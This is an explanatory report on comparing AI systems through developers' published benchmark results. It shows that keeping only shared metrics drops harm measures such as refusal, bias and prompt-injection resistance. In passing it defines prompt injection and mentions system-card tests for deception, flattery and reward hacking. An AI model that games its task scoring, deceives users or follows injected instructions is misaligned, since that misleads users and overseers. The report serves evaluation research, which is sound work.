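# Comparing AI systems on commonly reported metrics, and the harms this leaves out

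## What a comparison across AI developers is made of

A comparison of AI systems sets test results for models from several developers side by side, usually to help someone choose between them. Most comparisons use results that the developers have published. Developers do not all publish the same ones, so a common approach is to keep only the metrics that every developer has reported. If developers leave out measures of harm more often than measures of skill, this approach gives skill more weight, and the system that ranks first may not be the one a careful buyer would want.

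### Developers, models and metrics

A developer is the company or laboratory that trains a model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It can be hard to tell which model a result belongs to. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results into one database and found the same model listed as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share an underlying model but differ in safeguards and access. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everybody, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Which product was tested hardly matters for a mathematics score, but it matters a great deal for a test of whether the system will help with a cyberattack.

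A metric is one scoring rule applied to one set of tasks. Many metrics come from benchmarks, which are standard tests that different people can run on different models. A benchmark's name does not fully identify a metric, so two developers who both report "MATH" may have reported different things. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH through five levels: the MATH family of tests, the collection in which the score appeared (one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis), the benchmark itself (MATH-500), the part of the benchmark (advanced mathematics) and the scoring rule (accuracy).

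### Model cards and system cards

Developers publish many of their results in a model card or a system card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the form. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They complained that a model's systematic errors came to light only after release, through the people it had already failed. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

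Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a model card, a record of one to two pages. Its nine sections ran from the model's details and intended use, through metrics and data, to ethical considerations and caveats. The developer would break results down by group (age, sex or skin type, for example) and by combinations of groups, because a model can do well overall but badly for one of these groups or combinations. The card was also designed to help people choosing between models compare them on ethics and fairness as well as traditional performance metrics.

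A system card extends the idea of a model card to the product around the trained model, including its filters, tools and instructions. In practice the labels now overlap. Google uses the older name, "model card", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes such cards as intended to provide essential information, including "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance." OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards that cover much the same topics.

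Model and system cards have grown well beyond one to two pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong of one of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, gives that card's length as 319 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests, bias, child safety, election integrity and the model's conduct as an agent, when it acts on a computer instead of only answering questions. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe model and system cards as to some extent a standard reporting mechanism, but note that even the widely used ones differ, particularly in which evaluations they report.

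People deciding whether to adopt a system commonly rely on the results developers report in these documents, partly because running the tests themselves would take computation, according to Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues. Some older evidence suggests that model cards influence adoption. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on downloads.

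Journalists also use the cards and notice when one is missing. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9, 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although the company had committed at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16. Reporters covering a launch on the day work to shorter deadlines, so a system card of several hundred pages is of little use to them. Franzen (2026) wrote *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* within an hour of the announcement and led with record benchmark scores and a 20 percent price cut.

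Regulators have a more formal interest. Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk, and the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models gives outsiders a framework for sorting test results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), for instance, groups benchmark evidence by category of systemic risk and lets the user change how the scores combine. Makers of indices survey many developers at once and depend heavily on what those developers disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found system cards specific to the agent, rather than to its underlying model, for only four.

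### Capability metrics and harm metrics

A capability metric measures what a system can do when it works. SWE-bench Verified, a familiar example, requires the model to fix real bugs in software projects. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games whose rules the model must work out for itself. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

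A harm metric measures damage, unwanted behavior or failure. The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) measures how willing the model is to assist with serious crimes. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate and tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file the model will read. BBQ, an academic benchmark from 2021, measures social bias in a model's answers. Harm metrics can also cover effects beyond what a model says or does. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues use seven kinds of social impact, including carbon emissions and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

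Some metrics could count as either kind, and the most important of these measure false statements. A model that gets a fact wrong has performed badly and has also misled somebody. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists the factual quiz SimpleQA among its responsible-AI benchmarks, though a developer could equally present the score as a measure of knowledge.

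Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses wrong on the other 40 while the other declines to answer them. Both have an accuracy of 60 percent. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers, penalizes incorrect ones and does not penalize refusals to answer. On its scale from −100 to 100, the first model would score 20 and the second 60. Accuracy therefore belongs with the capability metrics and the rate of false answers with the harm metrics, even when both come from the same test. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates from 22 to 94 percent across 26 models on this benchmark.

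A model's rate of unnecessary refusals also means little without a measure of how it handles unsafe requests, and vice versa. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of refusing unsafe requests, but it is useless. OpenAI therefore reports both measures for GPT-6 Astra and says both have improved. This report counts needless refusals as a harm metric because they are unwanted behavior.

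Tests of dangerous skills are harder to classify. OpenAI's announcement presents a 100 percent score on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench as an achievement, next to the mathematics results. Anthropic reports the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 5.5 as part of a risk assessment. Both approaches are fair, since defenders and attackers use the same skills, but the choice affects any count of harm reporting. Stanford HAI includes Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on its responsible-AI list. A developer that reported only Cybench from that list would seem to have reported on harm, when it had mostly shown what its model can do. A comparison should mark such metrics so that readers can count them either way.

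### Downside risk

Downside risk is the chance and size of bad outcomes from using a system, as distinct from its average performance. In an invented example, System A completes 90 percent of office tasks and System B completes 92 percent, so B ranks first by completion rate. Each completed task is worth $10. B has a severe failure, such as deleting a client's records, once in 10,000 tasks, and A has one once in a million. Each severe failure costs $50,000. B's completed work is worth an average of $9.20 per task, and its severe failures cost an average of $5.00, which leaves $4.20. For A, the figures are $9.00 and $0.05, which leaves $8.95.

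The completion test would probably not reveal the problem either. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, B has about a 95 percent chance of showing no severe failure (0.9999 to the power of 500 is 0.951). If one does occur, it lowers the score by a fifth of a percentage point and looks like any other failed task. Even 500 tasks without a severe failure would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 500, which is 60 times B's true rate. OpenAI made the same point about its alignment tests in an amendment to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." Evaluators have to look for such failures with tasks that provoke them, and then report the result separately.

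Averages can also hide frequent failures if these are concentrated in one kind of situation. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark, KaBLE, on which GPT-4o scored 98.2 percent on tasks that involved true beliefs and 64.4 percent when a user presented a false belief as their own. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. So even an average on a harm metric can make a model look safer than it is, depending on which conditions the testers chose.

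### The shared-metrics rule

A reporting table has a row for each developer and a column for each metric, with a result wherever the developer has published one. The table below is invented, and higher is better in every column.

| Developer | Coding | Mathematics | Refusal of harmful requests | Resistance to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 91 | not published | not published |
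| B | 79 | 88 | 97 | 94 |
| C | 75 | 90 | 95 | not published |

A shared metric is one for which every developer in the comparison has published a result. The strict form of the shared-metrics rule keeps only these metrics. The loose form keeps any metric for which the share of developers reporting it reaches a set threshold above one half. In the invented table, the strict rule keeps coding and mathematics. A loose rule with a threshold of 60 percent also keeps refusal, which two of the three developers report.

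The strict rule drops a metric if even one developer doesn't report it, so adding a developer to the table can shorten the list of metrics but never lengthen it. The loose rule keeps more metrics but leaves empty cells, and whoever makes the comparison must decide how to treat them.

The main reason to compare AI systems on commonly reported metrics is that nobody can judge which of two systems is better from their scores on different tests. Stanford HAI credits a small number of shared capability benchmarks with making it straightforward to compare models, check results independently and follow progress over time. Using shared metrics is also fairer to developers. A missing result is not a bad result, and a developer can object with some justification to losing points on a test it never ran. Stanford HAI cautions that gaps in its tables do not necessarily mean neglect, because developers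 test for harms internally and rarely disclose the results in a comparable form.

The rule is also cheap to apply because it needs only published figures and a little arithmetic, whereas filling a gap means running a test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* records 275 million output tokens (fragments of words) for one run of the firm's own tests on that model at one setting. At the list price of $40 per million, the output alone comes to $11,000.

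Whether these reasons hold up depends partly on which metrics the rule excludes. In the invented table, it excludes both harm metrics and keeps both capability metrics. Real reporting seems to show a similar pattern, since Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report the standard capability benchmarks, while most cells in its responsible-AI table are empty. If that pattern is general, the rule disproportionately removes harm metrics, whether or not anyone applying it intends that.

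Leaving out refusal scores can change which system looks best. On coding and mathematics alone, A leads the invented table with an average of 86.5, against 83.5 for B and 82.5 for C. If refusal is added at equal weight, A's rank depends on its unpublished refusal score. A stays first with a score above 91 and falls to last with a score below 87. The omission matters because the most capable system may not be the safest. Claude Opus 5.5 improved on its predecessor in coding, mathematics and computer use, but Anthropic found that it gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often. Anthropic also found that as an agent, without the extra safeguards of the released product, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the evaluation.

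## Recording what each developer has published

Finding out whether developers leave out harm metrics more often than capability metrics requires recording what their published documents report in a table and counting the gaps. Before reading any system cards, whoever compiles the table should write down which models and documents to include, which metrics get a column, and what a document must contain for a cell to count as filled, because any of these decisions can change the result.

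### Models and dates

Each developer's row must refer to one exact model, often the developer's flagship on a fixed date. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, using each company's flagship as of May 2025. It selected flagships based on the resources behind the model, its capabilities and its impact on society.

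The date matters because a developer's documentation can change from one model to the next. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 points out of 100 for Grok 3, none of them for disclosures about risk. The same month, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models and put xAI among the best developers, at about 80 percent. Its review included the card for a newer model, Grok 4.1. That card dealt mainly with refusals, resistance to attack and skills that could be used for good or harm. The two studies also addressed different questions, so the newer card probably explains only part of the gap.

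All rows need the same cut-off date, or a developer whose documents the compiler reads last gets extra time to publish. The table also needs a rule for results that came out months after the model. Wan and colleagues award points for risk and capability evaluations only if the company disclosed the results at release. That suits an index of company conduct, because the first users had to choose without any results published later. For somebody choosing a system in December, it makes no difference whether a result came out in April or June, so a comparison of systems can accept anything published by the cut-off date, provided it concerns the same version of the model. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated at least a week after the model's release, would count under this rule but not under Wan and colleagues' rule. If the table records both the release date and the publication date, readers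 can apply either rule.

### Documents

The record should cover the same kinds of documents for every developer and include more than system cards. Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index did not submit their own report. For these, Wan and colleagues searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and reports to regulators, and a Chinese-speaking team member handled the Chinese-language material from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

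Even the main documents differ considerably. Mamirov and colleagues compared those for Grok 4.1 and four other frontier models. Google's card for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety tests, while Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasized the environmental footprint, safeguards and fine-tuning. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests by outside organizations and tests for deception and flattery. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 was the most detailed about the system as a whole. It also covered reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of its task, and the risks of the model acting as an agent. Someone who knows one developer's format can easily overlook a result in another's.

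Even a careful search misses some published information. Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their human team for those six companies. On average, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 of the 100 questions and found information that people had missed on 13. People did better when the answer required close reading of a few long documents, while the agent did better when the answer was scattered across many pages. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found. A blank cell therefore means that the search found nothing, though the developer may still have published the information.

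Documents also change after publication. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures unannounced changes that AI developers make to their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage serious risks. A link to a live page is therefore poor evidence of what the page contained on the cut-off date, so the compiler should save a dated copy.

### Metrics

The compiler should choose the metrics before checking which developers report them. Someone who reads system cards first will tend to list only the tests that appear in them. The table will then have no column for a harm that no developer tests for, which makes coverage look better than it is.

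In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) used a strict procedure to audit what 41 documents, including 12 system cards, disclose about the conditions behind a benchmark score, such as whether the test questions might have been in the model's training data. They fixed a coding manual and publicly registered their plan before coding began. They amended the manual once, after a pilot on nine documents.

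Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the previous 100 questions unchanged in the 2025 edition of their index. Earlier editions had shown companies disclosing nothing on some topics, so the team narrowed several questions. For example, they asked about a developer's five largest sources of data instead of every source. This makes sense for an index meant to encourage disclosure, but in a table meant to measure gaps, narrowing a column because it was empty would hide the gap.

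An outside list of harms is a safer starting point. Mamirov and colleagues drew theirs from the documentation requirements of the EU AI Act, the transparency index and the categories they found in existing cards. They then gave each section a weight, with the most for safety:

| Section | Items | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 9 | 25 |
| Critical risk | 5 | 20 |
| Model details | 9 | 15 |
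| Model data | 3 | 15 |
| Intended use | 3 | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 3 | 6 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 3 | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 1 | 4 |

The items add up to 36, although the paper's text gives the number as 23. Mamirov and colleagues argue that weights bring out serious gaps that an unweighted score would hide. Weights also affect which gaps look largest. Across the 50 models, documentation lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each of these items is worth four points per model, so the losses are 74, 62 and 58 percent of the 200-point maximum. Energy use is worth only one point per model, so even if no developer had reported it, the loss would have been 50 points, far below deception. To measure coverage, it is simpler to count cells without weights and judge importance later.

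A table can also mislead if some columns are broader than others. Any test of bias fits in a column headed "bias", but only a score on the benchmark BBQ fits in one headed "BBQ". If the capability columns are broad ("coding", "mathematics") and the harm columns are narrow, the table will show a gap even if developers report both kinds equally often. *Evaluation Cards* traces a score through levels, from a family of tests down to a scoring rule, and these levels can help the compiler keep the columns equally broad. Broad columns show whether a developer reported anything on a subject, but comparing scores requires narrow ones, because two developers may follow different protocols under one metric name. The compiler can serve both purposes by using broad columns and noting the exact benchmark in each cell.

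### What counts as a result

Wan and colleagues code each cell yes or no, which is quick and lets them report coverage as a percentage. However, they must decide whether each vague statement counts as a yes. Mamirov and colleagues use "detailed", "mentioned" and "absent". Angulo and colleagues use the equivalent numbers 2, 1 and 0, and add a code for questions that cannot apply to a document. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues score reports on social impact from 0 to 3.

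Three levels, plus a code for "not applicable", suit a reporting table well. A cell is "detailed" if the document identifies the test and the model and gives a result. It is "mentioned" if the developer states that it ran a test but gives no result. A warning about a risk, with no reference to a test, counts as "absent". Three invented examples show how the methods differ:

| Text in the document | Keyword search | Yes/no | Three levels |
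|---|---|---|---|
| "Refused 97% of 1,200 harmful requests," with the test named | Found | Yes | Detailed |
| "We tested the model extensively for bias" | Found | Depends on the coder | Mentioned |
| "The model may produce harmful content" | Found | Depends on the coder | Absent |

Coverage is then the number of detailed cells divided by the number of cells that apply. For example, a coding test does not apply to a model that only makes images, so the cell should not count against its developer.

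The result can depend on how the middle level is counted. Angulo and colleagues checked whether documents described the setup behind a score and how much effort the testers had put into getting the model's best performance. They found that 13 percent of the documents did so in full, or 92 percent if partial descriptions are counted.

### What surveys of model cards have found

The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?*, used 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as they stood in October 2022. Of these cards, 74.3 percent had a section on training, 17.4 percent had one on limitations, 15.4 percent had one on evaluation and 2.0 percent had one on environmental impact. Among the cards for the 100 most-downloaded models, 39 percent had a section on limitations and 47 percent had one on evaluation.

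Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 Hugging Face model cards three years later and found that the cards covered technical information much more often than safety information. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation, about 60 percent covered bias and fairness, and about 60 percent covered unsuitable uses. Only about 20 percent covered interpretability, or how far people can understand the model's inner workings. They write that fewer than half of the cards covered several safety categories, but interpretability is the only such category among the rates they report.

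A card counts toward these rates even if it only mentions a topic. The cards often covered safety and bias superficially, so the gap in actual results is probably wider than the gap between 90 and 65 percent. The two surveys do not establish a trend because their samples and section definitions differed.

Both had to find results under unexpected names. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 section names in the cards. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licenses under 8. In the 2022 survey, some cards gave the carbon emissions from training in a section called "Model Trained Using AutoTrain", named after the software that built the model and wrote that part of the card. A search of section titles would have missed them, so *What's documented in AI?* also searched the text. That method assigned a category to 89.5 percent of sections, but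 this figure does not measure how many assignments were correct. The analysis also removed tables and images before examining the text. It found evaluation results in only 26.9 percent of the evaluation sections, which is probably too low because developers often put scores in tables.

Keyword searches can also overcount. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, as of January 11, 2026, whose trained parameters anyone can download. All but two had a model card, and 256 had cards containing terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. But the list of terms for that category includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praises a model's "reasoning capabilities" counts. The list for information security, the most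 frequent category at 288 models, includes "capabilities" and "availability". These numbers are closer to an upper limit on mentions than to a count of tests. Chae and colleagues also found that safety sections often give a general warning without describing a test, the failures it revealed or the conditions under which safeguards fail.

Their more useful finding is that the number of safety terms in a card varied with the developer, with high counts for Meta and Google and low ones for Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation. This is consistent with the 2022 survey's finding that the top 100 models had fuller cards, because that survey compared popular models with all the others, while Chae and colleagues looked only at differences among popular ones. Among popular models, house style seems to matter more than demand, although the counts partly reflect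 how long the cards are.

The finding also supports giving each developer one row. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the 500, so a survey that counts models would count the company's habits nearly a hundred times. Angulo and colleagues had the same problem because 21 of their 41 documents came from seven organizations, so they grouped the documents by organization when calculating margins of error.

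### Checking the coding

A second person should code a sample without seeing the first person's answers. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this that saves work. To find leaderboards, which are public rankings of models, two authors checked about 10 percent of 7,190 software repositories. They disagreed on three cases and discussed what should qualify, and then one author checked the remaining repositories.

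That works when the question is fairly easy. Angulo and colleagues gave two outside coders a harder task. The coders had a manual, fixed search terms and a worked example, but they agreed on only 65 percent of the answers in the main set of 29 documents. They were supposed to start from the first capability score in each document, yet they chose the same benchmark in only 25 of 35. Many of their other disagreements were about whether a question applied to a document. A manual for a reporting table should therefore define what counts as a result and explain, with examples, when a metric applies.

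Raw agreement can be misleading when most cells are empty, as harm cells may well be. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed share of agreement, p_o, with the share that chance would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two coders each mark 90 of 100 cells absent. By chance they would agree on 82 cells (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Angulo and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses and found a median of 0.21 across eight questions. On two of the questions, kappa was zero even though the coders agreed 79 percent of the time, because nearly every answer was "absent".

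Wan and colleagues had two people score all 1,300 cells and report that they agreed on 89.4 percent. Companies averaged about 31 points out of 100 before they replied to their scores. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, they would agree 57 percent of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.75. A comparison of ten developers on 20 metrics has only 200 cells, so coding all of them twice is practical.

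Language models make the work much cheaper. For each item, the system built by Mamirov and colleagues searches the web, passes the results to three language models and uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The vote can correct an error by one model, but if the search misses a document, all three will probably label the item "absent". They may also make the same errors about what counts as detailed. The paper describes the system as validated because it ran on many kinds of model, but reports no comparison with human coding.

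*Silent Revision* also used a language model for the first pass, and a later review changed 60 codes. Of these, 46 moved from "silent" to a new code, added to the manual for partly announced changes. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 items and came within eight percentage points of the study's main rates. That is encouraging, but models from one family may make the same errors, and no one but the author coded the items independently. It is safest to use a language model to find passages that may contain a result and have a person decide how to code each cell.

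### Keeping the source of every entry

Every filled cell should record the exact model version, the benchmark and scoring rule, the result, the document and page, the publication date and where a copy of the document is saved. Angulo and colleagues required a page reference for every positive code and a search with set terms before coding anything as "absent". Following the same rules here lets a critic check blank cells as easily as filled ones.

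The entry should also identify who ran the test. In the database behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so there is usually no other party's result to check against. If an outside tester has published a result that the developer has not, the compiler should record it separately so that the table does not show the developer as having reported it.

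Developers can help find mistakes. Wan and colleagues sent each company its scores, and the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some of that rise may reflect new disclosures rather than errors in the first count. Companies also have much more reason to challenge a missing point than a generous one, so their replies will tend to increase coverage. The compiler should keep the table as it stood before the replies and mark each later change with its date and reason.

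## Counting what is lost when only shared metrics are kept

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has two tables showing which benchmark results developers reported for the same seven models. One table lists nine capability benchmarks, and the other lists nine harm benchmarks, which the report calls "responsible AI" benchmarks. Developers reported more than half of the possible results in the first table and roughly a tenth in the second. Keeping only the benchmarks reported for most of the seven models would retain at least three capability benchmarks and drop every harm benchmark.

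### Coverage

The capability list includes GPQA (science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified. On the harm list, BBQ measures bias, SimpleQA measures factual errors, HarmBench and StrongREJECT test whether a model complies with harmful requests, and Toxic WildChat tests it on toxic conversations. The other four measure dangerous skills. WMDP covers knowledge useful for weapons, Cybench covers hacking, and MakeMePay and MakeMeSay cover manipulation. These four count as harm metrics here at first, as they do in the Index.

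| Model | Capability results (of 9) | Harm results (of 9), as published | Harm results, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 | 8 of 63 |
| Coverage | 57% | 8% | 13% |

The correction concerns Grok 4.1, which has no ticks in the Index. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, dated November 17, 2025, gives results for WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay. The model completed 39 percent of the Cybench tasks without guidance and never succeeded on MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Stanford HAI is therefore wrong that only Claude Opus 4.5 has results for more than two of the nine. The notes on method at the start of the chapter's appendix explain how Stanford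 HAI searched conference papers but not how it assigned the ticks, so it is hard to tell whether it overlooked the card or had a reason to exclude it.

Other blanks may be wrong too, but harm coverage would match capability coverage only if 28 of the 55 remaining blanks were mistakes. Three of Grok 4.1's nine harm blanks were mistakes. If errors were as common for the other six models, harm coverage would still be only about 38 percent. Even that estimate is probably too high, because an oversight is most likely where a model has no ticks at all, as was the case for Grok 4.1.

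### The odds ratio

The odds ratio expresses the gap between the two kinds of metric as a single number. The odds for each kind are its filled cells divided by its empty cells, and the odds ratio divides one by the other:

odds ratio = (filled capability cells / empty capability cells) / (filled harm cells / empty harm cells)

For the published tables, this ratio is (36/27) / (5/58), or about 15. With the correction, it is (36/27) / (8/55), or about 9. Three cells change the ratio this much because one side has so few filled cells.

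Developers are 4.5 times as likely to report a capability result as a harm result (57 percent against 13), even though the odds ratio is 9. The ratio of percentages is easier to explain, but its maximum depends on harm coverage. If harm coverage were 50 percent, capability coverage could be at most twice as high. The odds ratio has no such limit, so it works better for comparing tables with different overall coverage.

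### Which benchmarks survive

Coverage measures what developers published. To find out what a shared-metrics rule does with it, set a threshold and count the benchmarks that pass. The totals for each model limit how many can pass at each threshold:

| Models that must report a benchmark | Capability benchmarks kept (of 9) | Harm benchmarks kept (of 9), as published | Harm benchmarks kept, corrected |
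|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 8–9 | 4–5 | 4–8 |
| At least 2 | 8–9 | 0–1 | 0–3 |
| At least 3 | 6–9 | 0 | 0–1 |
| At least 4 | 3–9 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 5 | 0–6 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 6 | 0–3 | 0 | 0 |
| All 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for four models shows the loose rule, with a threshold just above one half. At least three capability benchmarks pass it. Grok 4.1 has no ticks, so no benchmark can have more than six. If only two benchmarks passed, they would have at most 12 ticks, and the other seven would have at most three each, or 21. The total would be at most 33, but there are 36 ticks. The true number of passing benchmarks is probably four or more, because Stanford HAI names MMLU, GPQA, AIME and SWE-bench Verified as benchmarks that almost all developers report.

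No harm benchmark can satisfy the rule. Only four models have any harm results, and GPT-5.2's single result is for StrongREJECT, which none of the others report, so any other harm benchmark has results for at most three models. The rule would therefore discard all eight published harm results, when another 55 are already missing.

A threshold magnifies a difference in coverage. Suppose that each of *n* developers reports any given metric with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least *t* of them report it is

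P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* developers out of *n*. With seven developers and a threshold of four, a metric with 57 percent coverage survives about 65 percent of the time. A metric with 13 percent coverage survives about 0.7 percent of the time. Coverage differs by a factor of 4.5, but survival differs by a factor of about 100. Real developers do not choose independently, since they tend to report the tests that their competitors report, so the formula is no substitute for counting. It does show why a moderate gap in reporting can become a nearly total gap in the comparison.

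### The choice of developers

The strict rule keeps nothing from either table. Grok 4.1 alone is enough to eliminate every other developer's capability scores, because xAI devoted the model's card to safety tests. xAI is the only developer with more harm results than capability results.

If Grok 4.1 is left out, the strict rule keeps at most three capability benchmarks, because Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large have only three each. If those two are also left out, it keeps between three and six. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 alone, it keeps at least six of the nine. A comparison that includes these open models therefore has at most half as many capability benchmarks as one limited to the largest American developers.

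None of these choices brings back a harm benchmark. Of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, at least 18 share no harm benchmark, even after the correction. The other three are the pairs among Claude Opus 4.5, Mistral 3 Large and Grok 4.1. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which many buyers would want to compare, share at least seven capability benchmarks but no harm benchmark from the list.

### How much seven developers can show

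The usual formula for an odds ratio's margin of error gives a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 22 for the corrected tables. This interval is too narrow because the formula treats the 126 cells as independent, when cells from one developer tend to be correlated. For example, a company that publishes a short card leaves many cells empty at once.

Dropping each model in turn and recalculating gives an odds ratio between about 6 (without Gemini 3) and about 20 (without Grok 4.1). No single developer accounts for the gap, although one changes its size considerably.

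Another check is to treat each developer as one observation. Six of the seven report more of the capability list than of the harm list. Grok 4.1 is the exception, with more of the harm list reported. If both directions were equally likely, at least six of seven would favor capability about 6 percent of the time (8 of the 128 possible outcomes). The 2026 tables alone are therefore suggestive but far from conclusive, though earlier editions of the Index add to the evidence.

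### The 2024 and 2025 editions

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* had similar tables for five models, and the 2025 report had them for seven. The last two columns give the number of benchmarks reported for more than half of the models.

| Edition | Capability coverage | Harm coverage | Odds ratio | Capability benchmarks kept | Harm benchmarks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
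| 2024 | 35 of 45 (78%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 6 | 7–9 of 9 | 1 of 5 |
| 2025 | 34 of 42 (81%) | 17 of 63 (27%) | 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 0–2 of 9 |
| 2026, as published | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 15 | 3–9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 2026, corrected | 36 of 63 (57%) | 8 of 63 (13%) | 9 | 3–9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

In all three editions, developers reported a much larger share of the capability list than of the harm list. The capability share was larger for 18 of the 19 models, and Grok 4.1 is the only exception. The models come from only seven companies, so they are not 19 independent cases, but the pattern does not depend on one year or one set of models.

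The only harm benchmark that passed in 2024 was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give truthful answers. According to Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* (2024), OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic used it for GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, while Google and Mistral did not use it. A comparison that kept only shared metrics would therefore have included TruthfulQA for the first three companies, but adding Google or Mistral would have removed it. A year later, Stanford HAI noted that TruthfulQA had struggled to gain adoption and left it off the new list.

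The odds ratios don't establish that the gap grew between 2024 and 2025, because the lists changed too much. BBQ is the only harm benchmark in both editions. The 2025 and 2026 editions allow a better comparison of harm reporting because they use the same nine harm benchmarks. On these, coverage fell from 27 percent to 13 percent after the correction.

Nearly all of that fall comes from OpenAI. The 2025 edition included two of its models, o1 and GPT-4.5, and each had results on six of the nine harm benchmarks. In the 2026 edition, GPT-5.2 had a result on one. Coverage for all other developers combined was low in both years and hardly changed, at 5 of 45 cells (11 percent) in 2025 and 7 of 54 (13 percent) in 2026.

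The same figures show a weakness in counting ticks. If a developer moves from standard tests to its own, a table of standard tests will show no results for it, even though it still publishes them. OpenAI, for example, had not stopped publishing safety results. Its card for GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, had the fullest safety evaluations of the five that Mamirov and colleagues compared.

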